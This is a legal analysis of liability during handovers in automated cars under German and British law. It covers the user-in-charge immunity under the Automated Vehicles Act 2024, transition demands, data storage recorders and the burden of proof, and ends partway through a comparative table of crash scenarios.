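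That explains why the supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off, but not the supervisor's other duties. The recommendations, as the government describes them, did not require anyone to judge a manoeuvre or talk to stranded passengers. Someone has to do these things regardless of the treaty, because a vehicle that stops rather than break a rule will sometimes get stuck. The treaty argument has also become weaker since Article 34bis relaxed the Convention's requirement of a driver. The practical case for a human who can help remains, but it does not require an engineer.

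### Approvals by 2026

The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport wanted driverless vehicles in regular operation by 2022. On 27 April 2026, the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and about 15 projects were running buses and shuttles in German cities. Mercedes and Volkswagen aimed to introduce robotaxis for business customers in 2026.

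Manufacturers can also apply for EU type approval, but only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Germany still requires a separate approval for the operating area.

Tests of autonomous functions provide little evidence of how well remote supervision works, because a supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle continuously. In regular operation, the supervisor may be many kilometres away and busy with another vehicle when a request arrives. No German operator has yet shown how many vehicles one person can handle.

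### Remote driving

Germany regulates remote driving separately, in the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung of July 2025. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe it as allowing a person at a distance to take control of a vehicle. A remote driver who met the removal van would steer around it, watching for oncoming traffic and braking if necessary. The dynamic driving task would pass to a human, as it does at Level 3, but one outside the car.

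The radio link therefore matters much more for remote driving than for technical supervision. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 7 m during a half-second delay, so a remote driver could brake too late for a pedestrian. The same delay hardly affects a supervisor who is deciding whether a stationary shuttle may set off. If the link fails, the remote driver can no longer steer or brake, whereas a vehicle under technical supervision must still be able to stop itself.

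A remote driver would probably also face the presumption of fault that applies to drivers, since he or she is driving. Releasing a manoeuvre does not make a technical supervisor a remote driver, and the Act does not require the control centre to have a steering wheel.

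## Britain's user-in-charge: immunity and when it ends

German law treats a person using an automated driving system as the driver and sets out when they may look away. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives that person a separate status, the user-in-charge, who commits no offence as a result of how the car drives itself. The immunity lapses if the car asks the user to take over and the user does not do so in time. As of September 2026, nobody could have this status, because ministers may not authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which was still a draft.

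### Who becomes a user-in-charge

A car with type approval under Regulation 157 counts as self-driving in British law only if the Secretary of State for Transport also authorises it, after deciding that it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The authorisation covers particular features of the car and specifies where each may be used and how the user switches it on and off. One car could have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that does not.

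Section 46, in the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, defines the user-in-charge as a person who is in the car and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while its user-in-charge feature is on. The commuter therefore becomes the user-in-charge when the system is switched on, and an ordinary driver again after taking the wheel.

The user-in-charge role comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Great Britain. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), explains why they dropped an earlier idea that the user could stand outside the car, in direct sight of it. Consultees had pointed out that someone who can see a car cannot necessarily see the road in front of it. A person who has got out may also walk away.

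A commuter who climbs into the back seat while the car is driving stops being the user-in-charge and loses the immunity, but the law still treats them as the driver. They also commit a new offence, because nobody is in position to control the car. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted a new role

The Law Commissions started from research showing that people are worse at watching a task passively than at doing it. Once their attention has wandered, they can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions saw a sharp legal difference between a very good assistance system and a self-driving system, even though the two may be technically similar, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". If the law allows people to stop paying attention, it cannot fairly punish them for failing to notice something.

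The user-in-charge has a special status, rather than being a passenger, because they may have to drive later in the journey and so must be licensed and sober from the start. Of the 139 people and organisations who answered the first consultation's question about this status, 110 supported it. French law keeps the term "driver", but similarly does not hold the person criminally responsible for the car's manoeuvres while the system is in control.

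### What the immunity covers

Under section 47, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The immunity covers the car's use of its lights and indicators, as well as the most serious driving offences, such as causing death by dangerous driving. If the car speeds or runs into the back of a van while the commuter is reading, the commuter has committed no driving offence.

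French law gives drivers immunity only if they switched the system on in accordance with its terms of use. The Law Commissions rejected that condition because manufacturers could keep adding to the terms to shift blame. A manual might exclude heavy rain, for example, and leave the user to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions instead wanted the car to prevent the system from being switched on in such conditions. This avoids a weakness of the German Act, which lets the manufacturer's description of the system determine part of the driver's duty.

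In Britain, misuse ends the user-in-charge's immunity only if the feature is operating outside its authorised places or circumstances because someone deliberately interfered with the car's equipment. The user must have done this or known that somebody else had. The Law Commissions gave the example of someone warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer to start a system designed to stay off in freezing weather.

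### The duties that remain

For everything except the manner of driving, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) and the Law Commissions' report give examples of what this involves:

| Duty | What the commuter has to do |
|---|---|
| Fitness to drive | Hold a licence, and stay sober and awake |
| Insurance | Make sure that the car has cover |
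| Roadworthiness and loading | Check the car and secure the load before setting off |
| Child passengers | Make sure that they wear seat belts |
| Accidents | Exchange details and report the accident where the law requires it |
| Parking | Check that the car may stand where it is before leaving it |
| Tolls and charges | Pay them, even if the car chose the route |

The duty after an accident is sensibly limited, because the courts already accept that drivers are not guilty of failing to report a collision if they prove they did not know about it. A user-in-charge who was watching a film when the car scraped a barrier may well need that defence.

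For parking offences, the immunity ends only if the user leaves the car "voluntarily". A user who leaves a broken-down car in a live lane to get behind the crash barrier arguably does not do so voluntarily, and should not be punished for where the car stopped.

The Law Commissions cite a 1986 case in which a court convicted a driver of causing death by reckless driving after he set off with a badly secured load, which fell from his trailer and killed a pedestrian. A user-in-charge could not face the modern equivalent of that charge, because the immunity covers all the dangerous driving offences. Parliament therefore made it a separate offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies. The danger must have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on, so the offence does not cover a strap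 that works loose ten miles later.

The Act does not list what the user may do while the car drives. The Department for Transport states that using a mobile phone remains illegal. The Law Commissions also wanted to ban sleeping, and to allow films only on a screen that cuts out when the car issues a transition demand. Existing regulations forbid driving within sight of a screen that shows anything unrelated to driving, so ministers would have to amend them before a user could legally watch a film. Section 50 lets ministers adapt older traffic laws in this way.

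### No duty to react before a demand

The Law Commissions considered Germany's rule that users must take over without being asked when the need is obvious, along with several similar rules. France requires users to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles, and an Australian proposal also covered mechanical failures. Under SAE's description of Level 3, the user is expected to notice a burst tyre and pull over.

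The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. Even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, typically by braking hard, and 612 people died in such crashes in the United States in 2019. Someone looking up from a book would probably do worse. A deaf user, or one listening to loud music, may not hear a siren. In the German debate, members of the Bundesrat had given road signs and bad weather as examples of obvious circumstances, but someone who is reading could easily miss them. The Commissions also suspected that such lists would reflect the car's limitations rather than what an inattentive person could notice, and that companies would use them to blame users for the system's failures.

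They concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough with a user who responds only to a clear and timely demand to take over. The car need not cope with a meteor strike, but it must detect any floods or fire engines it cannot handle and demand that the user take over. This is stricter than SAE Level 3, so a car that meets Level 3 but relies on its user to notice a burst tyre should not obtain authorisation in Britain.

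The great majority of consultees agreed. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) supported the principle but warned against taking it too far. It gave the example of a small fire inside the car, which might not affect the driving system at first. The Commissions replied that everyone aboard should react to a fire, but that doing so is not part of the dynamic driving task.

Their argument is strongest for dangers that someone reading in the car would not notice, such as a missed road sign, because a duty to notice them would produce convictions without preventing crashes. It is weaker when a passenger screams that the car is about to hit someone. The British rule gives up a possible warning in such cases so that the user knows exactly when the duty to drive begins.

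### What a transition demand must be like

Section 7 does not regulate cars directly. It obliges the Secretary of State to write authorisation requirements for any car that has to be able to issue a transition demand, and sets five aims for them, "so far as [the] Secretary of State considers reasonably practicable":

- Anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled users.
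- The transition period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period.
- The car gives a further alert at the end of the period.
- The car deals safely with a user who has not taken over by then.

The first aim means that a demand cannot rely on a chime alone. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, and this does not prevent people from driving, so the Law Commissions wanted every demand to include something the user can feel, such as a vibration. They thought it would be perverse if somebody licensed to drive an ordinary car could not use an automated one.

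The Commissions set no number of seconds for the second aim because they found too little evidence to fix a period in law. They treated the ten seconds in Regulation 157 as a minimum for motorway lane keeping. Some consultees doubted that taking over a moving car could ever be safe without much more than ten seconds' notice, while others wanted shorter periods in urgent situations. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the time on what users are typically allowed to do, such as eating, texting or watching a film. The Commissions left each company to justify its choice in a safety case, and expected the authority to issue guidance as evidence accumulated.

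The Department for Transport's notes give two versions of the fourth aim. In one passage, the alert warns the user that the immunity is about to end; in another, it tells the user that the period has ended. The first would be far more useful, since it leaves a last chance to take over. The Act refers to an alert "at the end" of the period, which fits either version.

The fifth aim was among the most controversial. A substantial minority of consultees thought a car should count as self-driving only if it could stop outside the traffic lanes when nobody responded to a demand to take over. The Law Commissions declined to require this in every case because some British motorways use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane, and the rule would sometimes hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver. The Commissions expected at least a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing,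 and left regulators free to require more. They also wanted companies to disclose how often users were likely to miss a demand.

### When the transition period runs out

If the car gives the commuter ten seconds' notice of the roadworks, the immunity continues for all ten seconds, even if the commuter could have taken over after four. It then ends under section 48, whether or not the commuter has touched the wheel.

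Missing the demand is not an offence in itself, and the user's liability depends on what happens next. If the car stops in a motorway lane, the Law Commissions thought the user could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and perhaps of careless or dangerous driving. If the car parks safely and legally at the roadside, the user commits no offence. Two people who sleep through identical demands could therefore be treated differently because only one has a car that can change lanes. It is hard to argue that one is more to blame than the other, although the law often punishes carelessness according to its results.

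Two exceptions protect the user. First, the immunity ends only if the car issued the demand as its authorisation requirements specify. If the seat should have vibrated and did not, a deaf commuter who missed the demand keeps the immunity. Second, the user keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching its requirements for handling a user who does not respond. If the car should have stopped with its hazard lights on but hit the cones instead, the sleeping commuter is not criminally liable for the crash.

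The second exception depends on what caused the danger. A correct stop in lane is the foreseeable result of the user's failure to take over, whereas the crash into the cones results from a fault in the car. The user is therefore, perhaps oddly, better protected after a botched stop than after a correct one.

It is less clear what offence a user without immunity commits. The Law Commissions recommended making the user criminally liable for anything the car does after the period ends, but the Act seems not to go that far. Section 49 applies traffic law to the user as it would apply to a driver who behaved in the same way, but does not treat the car's behaviour as the user's doing "when it is not in fact so brought about". A prosecutor would therefore probably have to rely on the commuter having slept or read on after a clear demand. That could well amount to careless driving, but it would less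 easily support a charge such as speeding if the car had set the speed.

#### A heart attack at the wheel

Consultees also worried about users who cannot respond because of a medical emergency. The insurer AXA wanted an explicit exemption. The Law Commissions thought existing law usually reached the right result for drivers in general, but through flawed rules. In England and Wales, the defence of automatism depends on whether the cause was external or internal. A diabetic who had taken insulin and not eaten could use the defence, but another who had not taken his insulin had to plead insanity.

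Scottish law makes a similar distinction and treats a heart attack as an internal cause, which does not qualify, although prosecutors seem not to apply the distinction strictly. The Commissions recommended a specific defence for Scotland and hoped for wider reform in England and Wales. Sections 46 to 52 contain no such defence, so a user who has had a stroke would have to rely on the general law or the prosecutor's discretion.

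### Is it safer to wait than to take over?

A user may take over before the car asks, and becomes a driver from that moment. This could be unfair if the car has already created the danger. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street. A user who takes the wheel to correct the mistake is immediately driving in the wrong direction.

Section 47(3) extends the immunity to an offence that results from something the car did while the person was its user-in-charge. The extension does not apply if the offence also results from that person's own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

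The first proposal was narrower and would have protected users only if a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. The Bar Council objected that even good drivers do not always drive equally well. CertiCAV, a project on certifying automated vehicles, described a driver who looks up from another activity, sees an imminent collision and grabs the wheel. That driver's best effort may be worse than that of someone who had been watching the road, and the threat of prosecution would hardly improve it. The Commissions accepted both points and widened the defence.

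Suppose the car misreads the temporary markings at the roadworks and heads for a parked van, without issuing a demand. The commuter happens to look up:

| What the commuter does | Position in criminal law |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car to it, and it hits the van | Immune |
| Takes over and brakes sensibly, but still hits the van | Protected by section 47(3) |
| Takes over and swerves into a motorcyclist | Protected only if a careful and competent driver could reasonably have done the same in the circumstances |
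| Takes over, avoids the van, then causes an unrelated crash a mile later | Liable like any other driver |

Waiting is therefore legally safer than stepping in, because only a user who steps in has to meet a standard. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had warned the Law Commissions against discouraging people from correcting the system's errors, and the Act does not entirely remove that risk.

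The rule probably matters little in practice. A user about to hit a van is unlikely to be thinking about section 47(3). The standard also takes account of the circumstances, which on the Commissions' reasoning should include the user having legitimately been reading a moment before. A hasty grab at the wheel can be worse than leaving the car to brake, which is some reason not to encourage it. The rule is hardest to accept when a user has been watching for several seconds, could easily have prevented a death and chose not to. Parliament could have excluded deliberate inaction from the immunity without reviving a general duty to watch the road.

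Once the car has issued a demand, a user benefits from waiting only until the transition period ends. Until then, the user can check the mirrors without fear of prosecution for being slow. After that, a user who has still not taken over is in a worse position than one who took over early.

The wording also creates a problem for users who take over promptly. Section 48 removes all of the immunity, including the protection in section 47(3), for acts after the transition period ends. Suppose the commuter takes over six seconds into a ten-second period, and in the eleventh second hits a cone because the car had entered the roadworks too fast. Read literally, the section removes the protection even though the commuter responded in time. Parliament can hardly have intended this. The Department for Transport says the rule makes people responsible for the outcome of not taking back control, and a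 court would probably apply it only to people who fail to do so.

### The company that answers for the driving

While the user is immune, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. This is the company that puts the car forward for authorisation, and may be its manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between the two. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to keep the car up to the standard for authorisation. A public register names the company for each authorised vehicle.

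The company is not prosecuted in the user's place. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, under the Act this is a traffic infraction, which the regulator handles. The regulator can issue a compliance notice or a redress notice, or impose a monetary penalty. The Secretary of State can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even after a single infraction.

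Suspension could affect every car of the same type at once. Owners could still drive their cars manually, but nobody could be a user-in-charge in them. Someone who uses the feature without reasonably being able to know about the suspension keeps the immunity, and the company might switch the feature off remotely to prevent such use.

A company commits a criminal offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information. The offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also be liable. If an honest error in a company's software kills a motorcyclist, the company faces civil sanctions, but it could be prosecuted if it had hidden the defect.

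The Law Commissions preferred this approach because it focuses on finding out what went wrong and preventing it happening again. That is a good reason, since a fine for one infraction would not correct the software in thousands of other cars. But they also acknowledged that the public wants bad driving that kills people to be treated as a crime. When an authorised car first causes a death, it will become clearer whether people accept a compliance notice where a human driver might have gone to prison.

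### The insurer pays first

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer directly compensates the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, as Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) explains.

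Under the 2018 Act, a person cannot claim if the sole cause of the accident was their own negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was not appropriate. This exception implies that a user-in-charge who was injured while using the system properly can claim. That would put them in a better position than a German Level 3 driver, who normally cannot claim under the keeper's strict liability.

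The end of the user's criminal immunity does not necessarily change who pays for a crash. The 2018 Act originally defined a car as driving itself when nobody was controlling it and nobody needed to monitor it. A car that is stopping automatically because its user slept through a demand to take over would seem to fit that definition. Another driver who ran into it could therefore still claim from its insurer, at least in part, even if the user faced prosecution.

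### What is in force

Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that rules against tampering with a car's software took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, most of the rules on permits for passenger services, such as robotaxis, followed on 15 May. Neither stage brought section 7 or sections 46 to 52 into force.

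Much of the detail is also missing, including how clear a demand has to be and how long the user has to respond. Ministers will set these in the authorisation requirements, and section 7 will have little practical effect until they do. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* reports that in December 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to develop the regulatory framework, with a deadline of 5 March 2026.

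Ministers must write the statement of safety principles with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improving road safety in Great Britain overall. The government consulted on the draft in 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's main themes, including obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation.

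Marketing restrictions will take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The restrictions reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, which partly addresses the insurers' old complaint that drivers would misunderstand what their cars could do. The government first planned to bring the whole Act into effect in 2026, but in 2025 it postponed this to late 2027, according to Wikipedia's article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

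A driver has no immunity until ministers authorise the car, however capable its system is. The Department for Transport says an unauthorised feature can serve only as driver assistance. A driver who brought a German Level 3 car to Britain today would therefore have to keep watching the road.

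## Recording and proving who was in control

Control can pass from the car to the driver within a second, and after a crash the driver and the manufacturer may disagree about when it did. The driver has an interest in saying the car was still driving, the manufacturer has an interest in saying it was not, and witnesses outside the car cannot see who was in control. The German motoring club ADAC says in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* that people should be held responsible only for their own culpable conduct, and that automated cars must document their driving without gaps.

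Regulation 157 requires every approved car to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The system's purpose became narrower over time. In *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, Doherty (2021) said that the UN expert group she co-chaired aimed to provide data that could establish the cause of any crash and the status of both system and driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed in September 2022 that the data could help to settle liability but that this was not the primary goal. That may explain some of the gaps in what the car must store.

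### What the car stores

Paragraph 8 of the March 2023 United Nations text sets a minimum list of events. These matter most for a handover:

| Event | Reasons that the entry must distinguish |
|---|---|
| Activation | None |
| Deactivation | Off switch; steering; braking while holding the wheel; accelerating while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver's braking; driver's accelerating; indicator |
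| Minimum risk manoeuvre | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | None, but its start and end are separate entries |
| Collision | None, but the trigger of the crash recorder is a separate entry |
| Severe failure | System or vehicle |

The car must also log when it reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Each entry has a date and a time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. Investigators must be able to identify the software version the car was running, which matters if the manufacturer has since released an update that corrects a fault.

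The reason codes are useful but coarse. "Driver unavailable" suggests that the driver had dozed off, whereas "unplanned event" could mean roadworks, rain or a missing lane marking. The list does not include the warning before an availability demand, the escalation after four seconds, or whether the seat vibrated. A deaf British user who missed a demand because the seat did not vibrate would need other evidence of the fault to keep the immunity.

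Later amendments have changed the list very little. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Supplement 1 changed the entry for an aborted lane change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes only a new paragraph on scope.

### What survives a crash

In a passenger car, the data must remain retrievable if the main power supply has failed, and also after an impact as severe as those in three UN crash tests, which are run at about 50 to 56 km/h. A car that hits a stationary lorry at 130 km/h has more than five times the energy of one travelling at 56 km/h, so approval does not guarantee that the record will survive the worst motorway crashes. The rule also does not require the data to survive a fire.

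When the memory is full, the newest entries replace the oldest. A footnote equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, about 14 a day, but the 2023 text does not require that capacity. If the car is still drivable after a collision, somebody should copy the data soon, before new entries overwrite it.

The DSSAD works alongside the event data recorder (EDR), a crash recorder under UN Regulation No. 160. Kleemann and Arzt (2023), in *Vertrauenswürdige IT für autonome Kfz*, explain that the EDR usually sits in the airbag control unit and keeps data only in a crash or similar event. Such recorders normally hold the car's speed and pedal use over the last few seconds. Anyone reading the EDR through the car's diagnostic port must also be able to retrieve the DSSAD entries from at least the 30 seconds before the EDR was triggered. If there are no entries from that period, the port must provide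 the last activation or deactivation since the car was switched on.

Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the British transport department, point out that the EDR typically records only crashes severe enough to fire the airbags, so it may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The DSSAD has a separate entry for any collision the car detects, which would help after a crash with a motorcyclist or a road worker. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) would add rollovers and automatic emergency braking to the EDR's triggers.

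### A crash 0.6 seconds after the takeover

Suppose the commuter is travelling at 130 km/h when the car issues a transition demand. The DSSAD records a deactivation at 17:42:08, with the reason "braking while holding the wheel", followed by a collision with the same timestamp. A lorry's dashcam with an accurate clock timestamps the impact at 17:42:08.6.

According to the recorded times, the commuter took over 0.6 seconds before the crash. But the car's clock may be off by up to a second in either direction, so the takeover could have come anywhere from 1.6 seconds before the impact to 0.4 seconds after it. At that speed, the range runs from 58 m before the point of impact to 14 m beyond it. The times therefore do not establish whether the system was still driving at impact.

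If several entries have the same timestamp, the regulation requires the data to show which came first. Here the deactivation came first, which rules out a takeover after the impact and means that the deactivation and the impact were at most 1.6 seconds apart.

The EDR can narrow this further. National law may require the car to remove dates and times from the DSSAD data that accompany the crash data, and to replace them with the interval between each entry and the EDR trigger. This protects privacy and suits this dispute better, because the interval does not depend on the car's clock matching the lorry's. However, paragraph 8 sets no separate accuracy requirement for the interval.

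| Question | What the two records can establish |
|---|---|
| Was the system off at the impact? | Yes, from the order of the entries |
| Had the car issued a demand? | Yes, with a broad reason |
| Had the car started to brake before the takeover? | Probably, from the speed and brake data |
| Was it braking hard by itself? | Yes, if there is an entry for an emergency manoeuvre |
| Had the commuter looked at the road? | No |
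| Could a careful driver still have avoided the crash? | Not without a reconstruction |

The last question is usually the most important. Braking at 8 m/s² for 0.6 seconds slows the car only from 130 to about 113 km/h. If the obstacle was already that close when the commuter took over, the system had probably missed it or reacted too late. If the true interval was 1.6 seconds, the same braking would have slowed the car to about 84 km/h, and an expert would have to consider whether steering could have helped. In both cases, the record shows who was in control at the impact, but not necessarily who caused it.

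### No code for the usual answer to a demand

A driver can end a takeover demand by holding the wheel while attentive, without steering or touching a pedal. Most careful handovers probably end this way, but none of the four listed reasons for deactivation describes it. A manufacturer might log it as a steering override, even though the driver overrode nothing. It could also add its own code, since the list is only a minimum. Read literally, the rule might not require it to log this deactivation at all, although that would defeat the purpose of the recorder.

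The missing code also leaves investigators with less information about where the driver was looking. The car accepts a grip on the wheel only if it finds the driver attentive, so a code for the grip would at least indicate that the driver had passed that check. A braking override does not indicate this. The list does not include the driver's gaze direction, so the camera may have checked it a moment before the crash without the DSSAD recording the result.

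GlobalAutoRegs reports that the DSSAD required by the 2026 rules for automated driving systems must also store a continuous series of data on the car's movement and sensors around a collision. A correction proposed in April would make images compulsory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Images of the road could show whether the crash was still avoidable. For now, motorway cars approved under Regulation 157 may keep a poorer record. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* notes that Sweden asked in January whether that regulation's recorder would follow the newer rules.

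### Who may read the data

Regulation 157 leaves access to the recorded data to national law. In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act (current text on Gesetze im Internet) requires a Level 3 car to store its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system issues a transition demand, or a technical fault occurs. Section 63a adds position, which is not on the UN list, but does not add the reasons for these events. The position can show that a car was on a country road where the system should have been off. However, ordinary satellite positioning is only accurate to several metres, so it cannot reliably distinguish the hard shoulder from the lane beside it.

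The authorities that punish traffic offences may receive the data on request, but only what they need for a check they have already begun. After an accident involving the car, the keeper must arrange for third parties to receive whatever data they need to bring or defend a claim. Researchers may receive anonymised data. The normal retention period is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

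Kleemann and Arzt point out, however, that the keeper can be a leasing or rental company while the customer has the car. They suggest that parliament could have placed the duty on whoever possesses the car.

Section 63b allows the transport ministry to specify where and how the car stores the data and who must ensure that it does. By 2023 the ministry had issued no such rules. The government had wanted an international agreement first, because national standards could have hindered trade. Meanwhile, lawyers debated three places to store the data. Storage in the car leaves the data with the user, who might tamper with them. Storage on the manufacturer's server prevents that, but the manufacturer might obstruct a claim against itself. Insurers preferred an independent trustee, and Hoeren reports in *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten?* that an Allianz representative called for one in January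 2018. The UN rules have since settled part of the debate by requiring that the data be accessible through the car's diagnostic port and protected against manipulation.

Britain has no fixed equivalent of section 63a. The Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers make collecting and sharing information a condition of authorisation, and lets the regulator demand information from the responsible company by notice. The detailed requirements had not yet been set when Chen and Hynd wrote in May 2025. Until they are, a British user cannot know how long the company would keep the record of a disputed handover.

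### Too much data, or too little

The Bundesrat criticised the German rules before parliament passed them in 2017. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the Bundesrat demanded that vehicles meet minimum standards of data protection and security as a condition of approval, and that the necessary ordinances be issued at the same time as the Act.

Kleemann and Arzt doubt that section 63a is constitutional. They consider six months too long to keep the data and fear that a central store of positions could reveal people's movements. They also object that the wording on access is vague enough to allow checks without suspicion, even where no one has been hurt. Yet they find the data too limited to clear a keeper or support a claim against the manufacturer, because the records lack sensor data and fault memory.

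One reply is that the recorder stores only a few facts about each change of control, and Kleemann and Arzt themselves say it collects relatively little data. They add that nobody may use it to compile driver profiles or route logs. The EDR holds even less identifying data. Regulation No. 160, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. According to EUR-Lex, EU law also requires that the EDR's data be protected against manipulation and that it be possible to anonymise them.

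These replies are convincing for the events but less so for the positions. With 14 entries a day, six months of positions would reveal where somebody works and when they travel. The car could keep positions only after a collision and rely on the time and order of events for everything else. That would weaken the evidence in a dispute over a speeding ticket that arrives weeks later. The complaint that the data are too thin is an argument for recording more, but more sensor data for a few seconds around a crash would be far less intrusive than months of locations.

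### What a British user has to prove

Section 51, in the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, divides the burden of proof. A person who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time in question and that the immunity had not ended with the transition period. They can prove the second point by showing either that time remained or that the car had never issued a proper demand. British courts normally require an accused who bears such a burden to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

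The recorder may not be precise enough to show whether a crash happened before or after the transition period ended. Suppose the period is ten seconds, and the recorder logs the demand at 17:42:00 and a collision with a van at 17:42:10, while the car is still driving itself. If each time could be off by up to a second, the real interval is between 8 and 12 seconds. Both times should come from the same clock, so much of the error will probably cancel out, but whole-second timestamps would still leave a range of 9 to 11 seconds. If the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre exactly when the period ends, the order of the entries would show whether the collision came before or after that. Ministers could also require the car to log the end of the period as a separate event.

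A record that the system was in control does not by itself settle who was liable in the seconds after the transition period, when the system is still driving but the user has lost the immunity. Chen and Hynd therefore oversimplify when they state that such a record would establish that the company, not the user, was liable.

The burden is lighter for a user who argues that the car mishandled their failure to respond. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, such as a witness who saw the car stop without hazard lights. The court must then accept the argument unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. The user does not also have to prove that the transition period was still running. The lighter burden is fair because someone who slept through the stop cannot know how the car carried it out. The DSSAD's minimum list does not include hazard lights, so the prosecution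 would probably need more data from the company.

The heavier burden is harder to defend. Without it, anyone caught speeding in an authorised car could claim that the car was driving and leave the prosecution to disprove it, but a working recorder would usually make that easy. The burden therefore matters most when the record has burned or been overwritten, when an innocent user is least able to meet it. A user who fails to prove the immunity is not automatically guilty, since the prosecution must still prove the offence. Section 51 also does not require a user who took over to prove that they then drove carefully, so the prosecution presumably has to show that they did not.

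### The burden in Germany

In a German civil claim, the driver must disprove the fault that the law presumes. In a criminal case that presumption does not apply. The court has to be convinced that the driver was guilty, and any remaining doubt counts in the driver's favour. If a fire destroyed the record of the commuter's crash, the same evidence could lead to different results:

| Case | What someone has to prove | If it remains unclear |
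|---|---|---|
| German claim against the driver | The driver must prove that they took the necessary care | The driver is liable |
| German prosecution | The court must be convinced of the driver's guilt | The court acquits |
| British prosecution, immunity | The user must prove their status and that the transition period had not ended the immunity | The user has no immunity |
| British prosecution, mishandled stop | The user must raise the issue and the prosecution must disprove it | The user keeps the immunity |

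A German commuter could therefore have to pay damages for a handover that a criminal court would not punish. The injured person can claim from the keeper without establishing who was in control, but that question matters again when the keeper's insurer tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. A record showing that the system was on when the car crashed does not prove that the system was defective.

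## Who answers at each moment: the same handovers under German and British law

Suppose a car approaches roadworks at 110 km/h, or about 31 metres a second, while its driver reads a novel. The handover could go wrong in four ways:

- Early takeover: The car issues a transition demand. The driver takes the wheel after four seconds and, two seconds later, hits a barrier that closes the lane. A passenger breaks an arm.
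- No response: The driver sleeps through the demand. Traffic blocks the way to the hard shoulder, so the car stops in its lane, about 18 seconds and 420 m after the demand began. A van runs into it and the van driver is hurt.
- Ignored smoke: Smoke rises from the bonnet before any demand. The driver looks up, sees it and goes back to the novel. A minute later the fire disables the brakes and the car hits a van, injuring its driver.
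- Missed closure: The system fails to recognise that the lane is closed, never issues a demand and hits a road worker.

The car is hypothetical, because Germany has approved no Level 3 system above 95 km/h and Britain has authorised none at all. For Britain, the table assumes that ministers have authorised the car, brought the 2024 Act fully into force and set a transition period of ten seconds.

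No court has tested any of these answers. An asterisk marks the answers most open to doubt because the law allows another reading.

| | Who could face prosecution | Who pays the injured person first | Who could face regulatory action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early takeover, Germany | The driver, if careless after taking the wheel | The keeper's insurer | The manufacturer, if the crash points to a defect |
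| Early takeover, Britain | The driver, if they drove worse than a careful driver would have in the circumstances* | The car's insurer | The responsible company, if the car had already broken a rule |
| No response, Germany | The driver, if at fault for not responding | The keeper's insurer, less the van driver's share | Probably nobody |
| No response, Britain | The user, though the offence is unclear* | The car's insurer, less the van driver's share* | The responsible company, if the stop counts as a traffic infraction* |
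| Ignored smoke, Germany | The driver | The keeper's insurer | The manufacturer, if a defect caused the fire |
| Ignored smoke, Britain | Nobody for the driving, but perhaps the user for using a dangerous car* | The car's insurer | The responsible company, if the car should have issued a demand |
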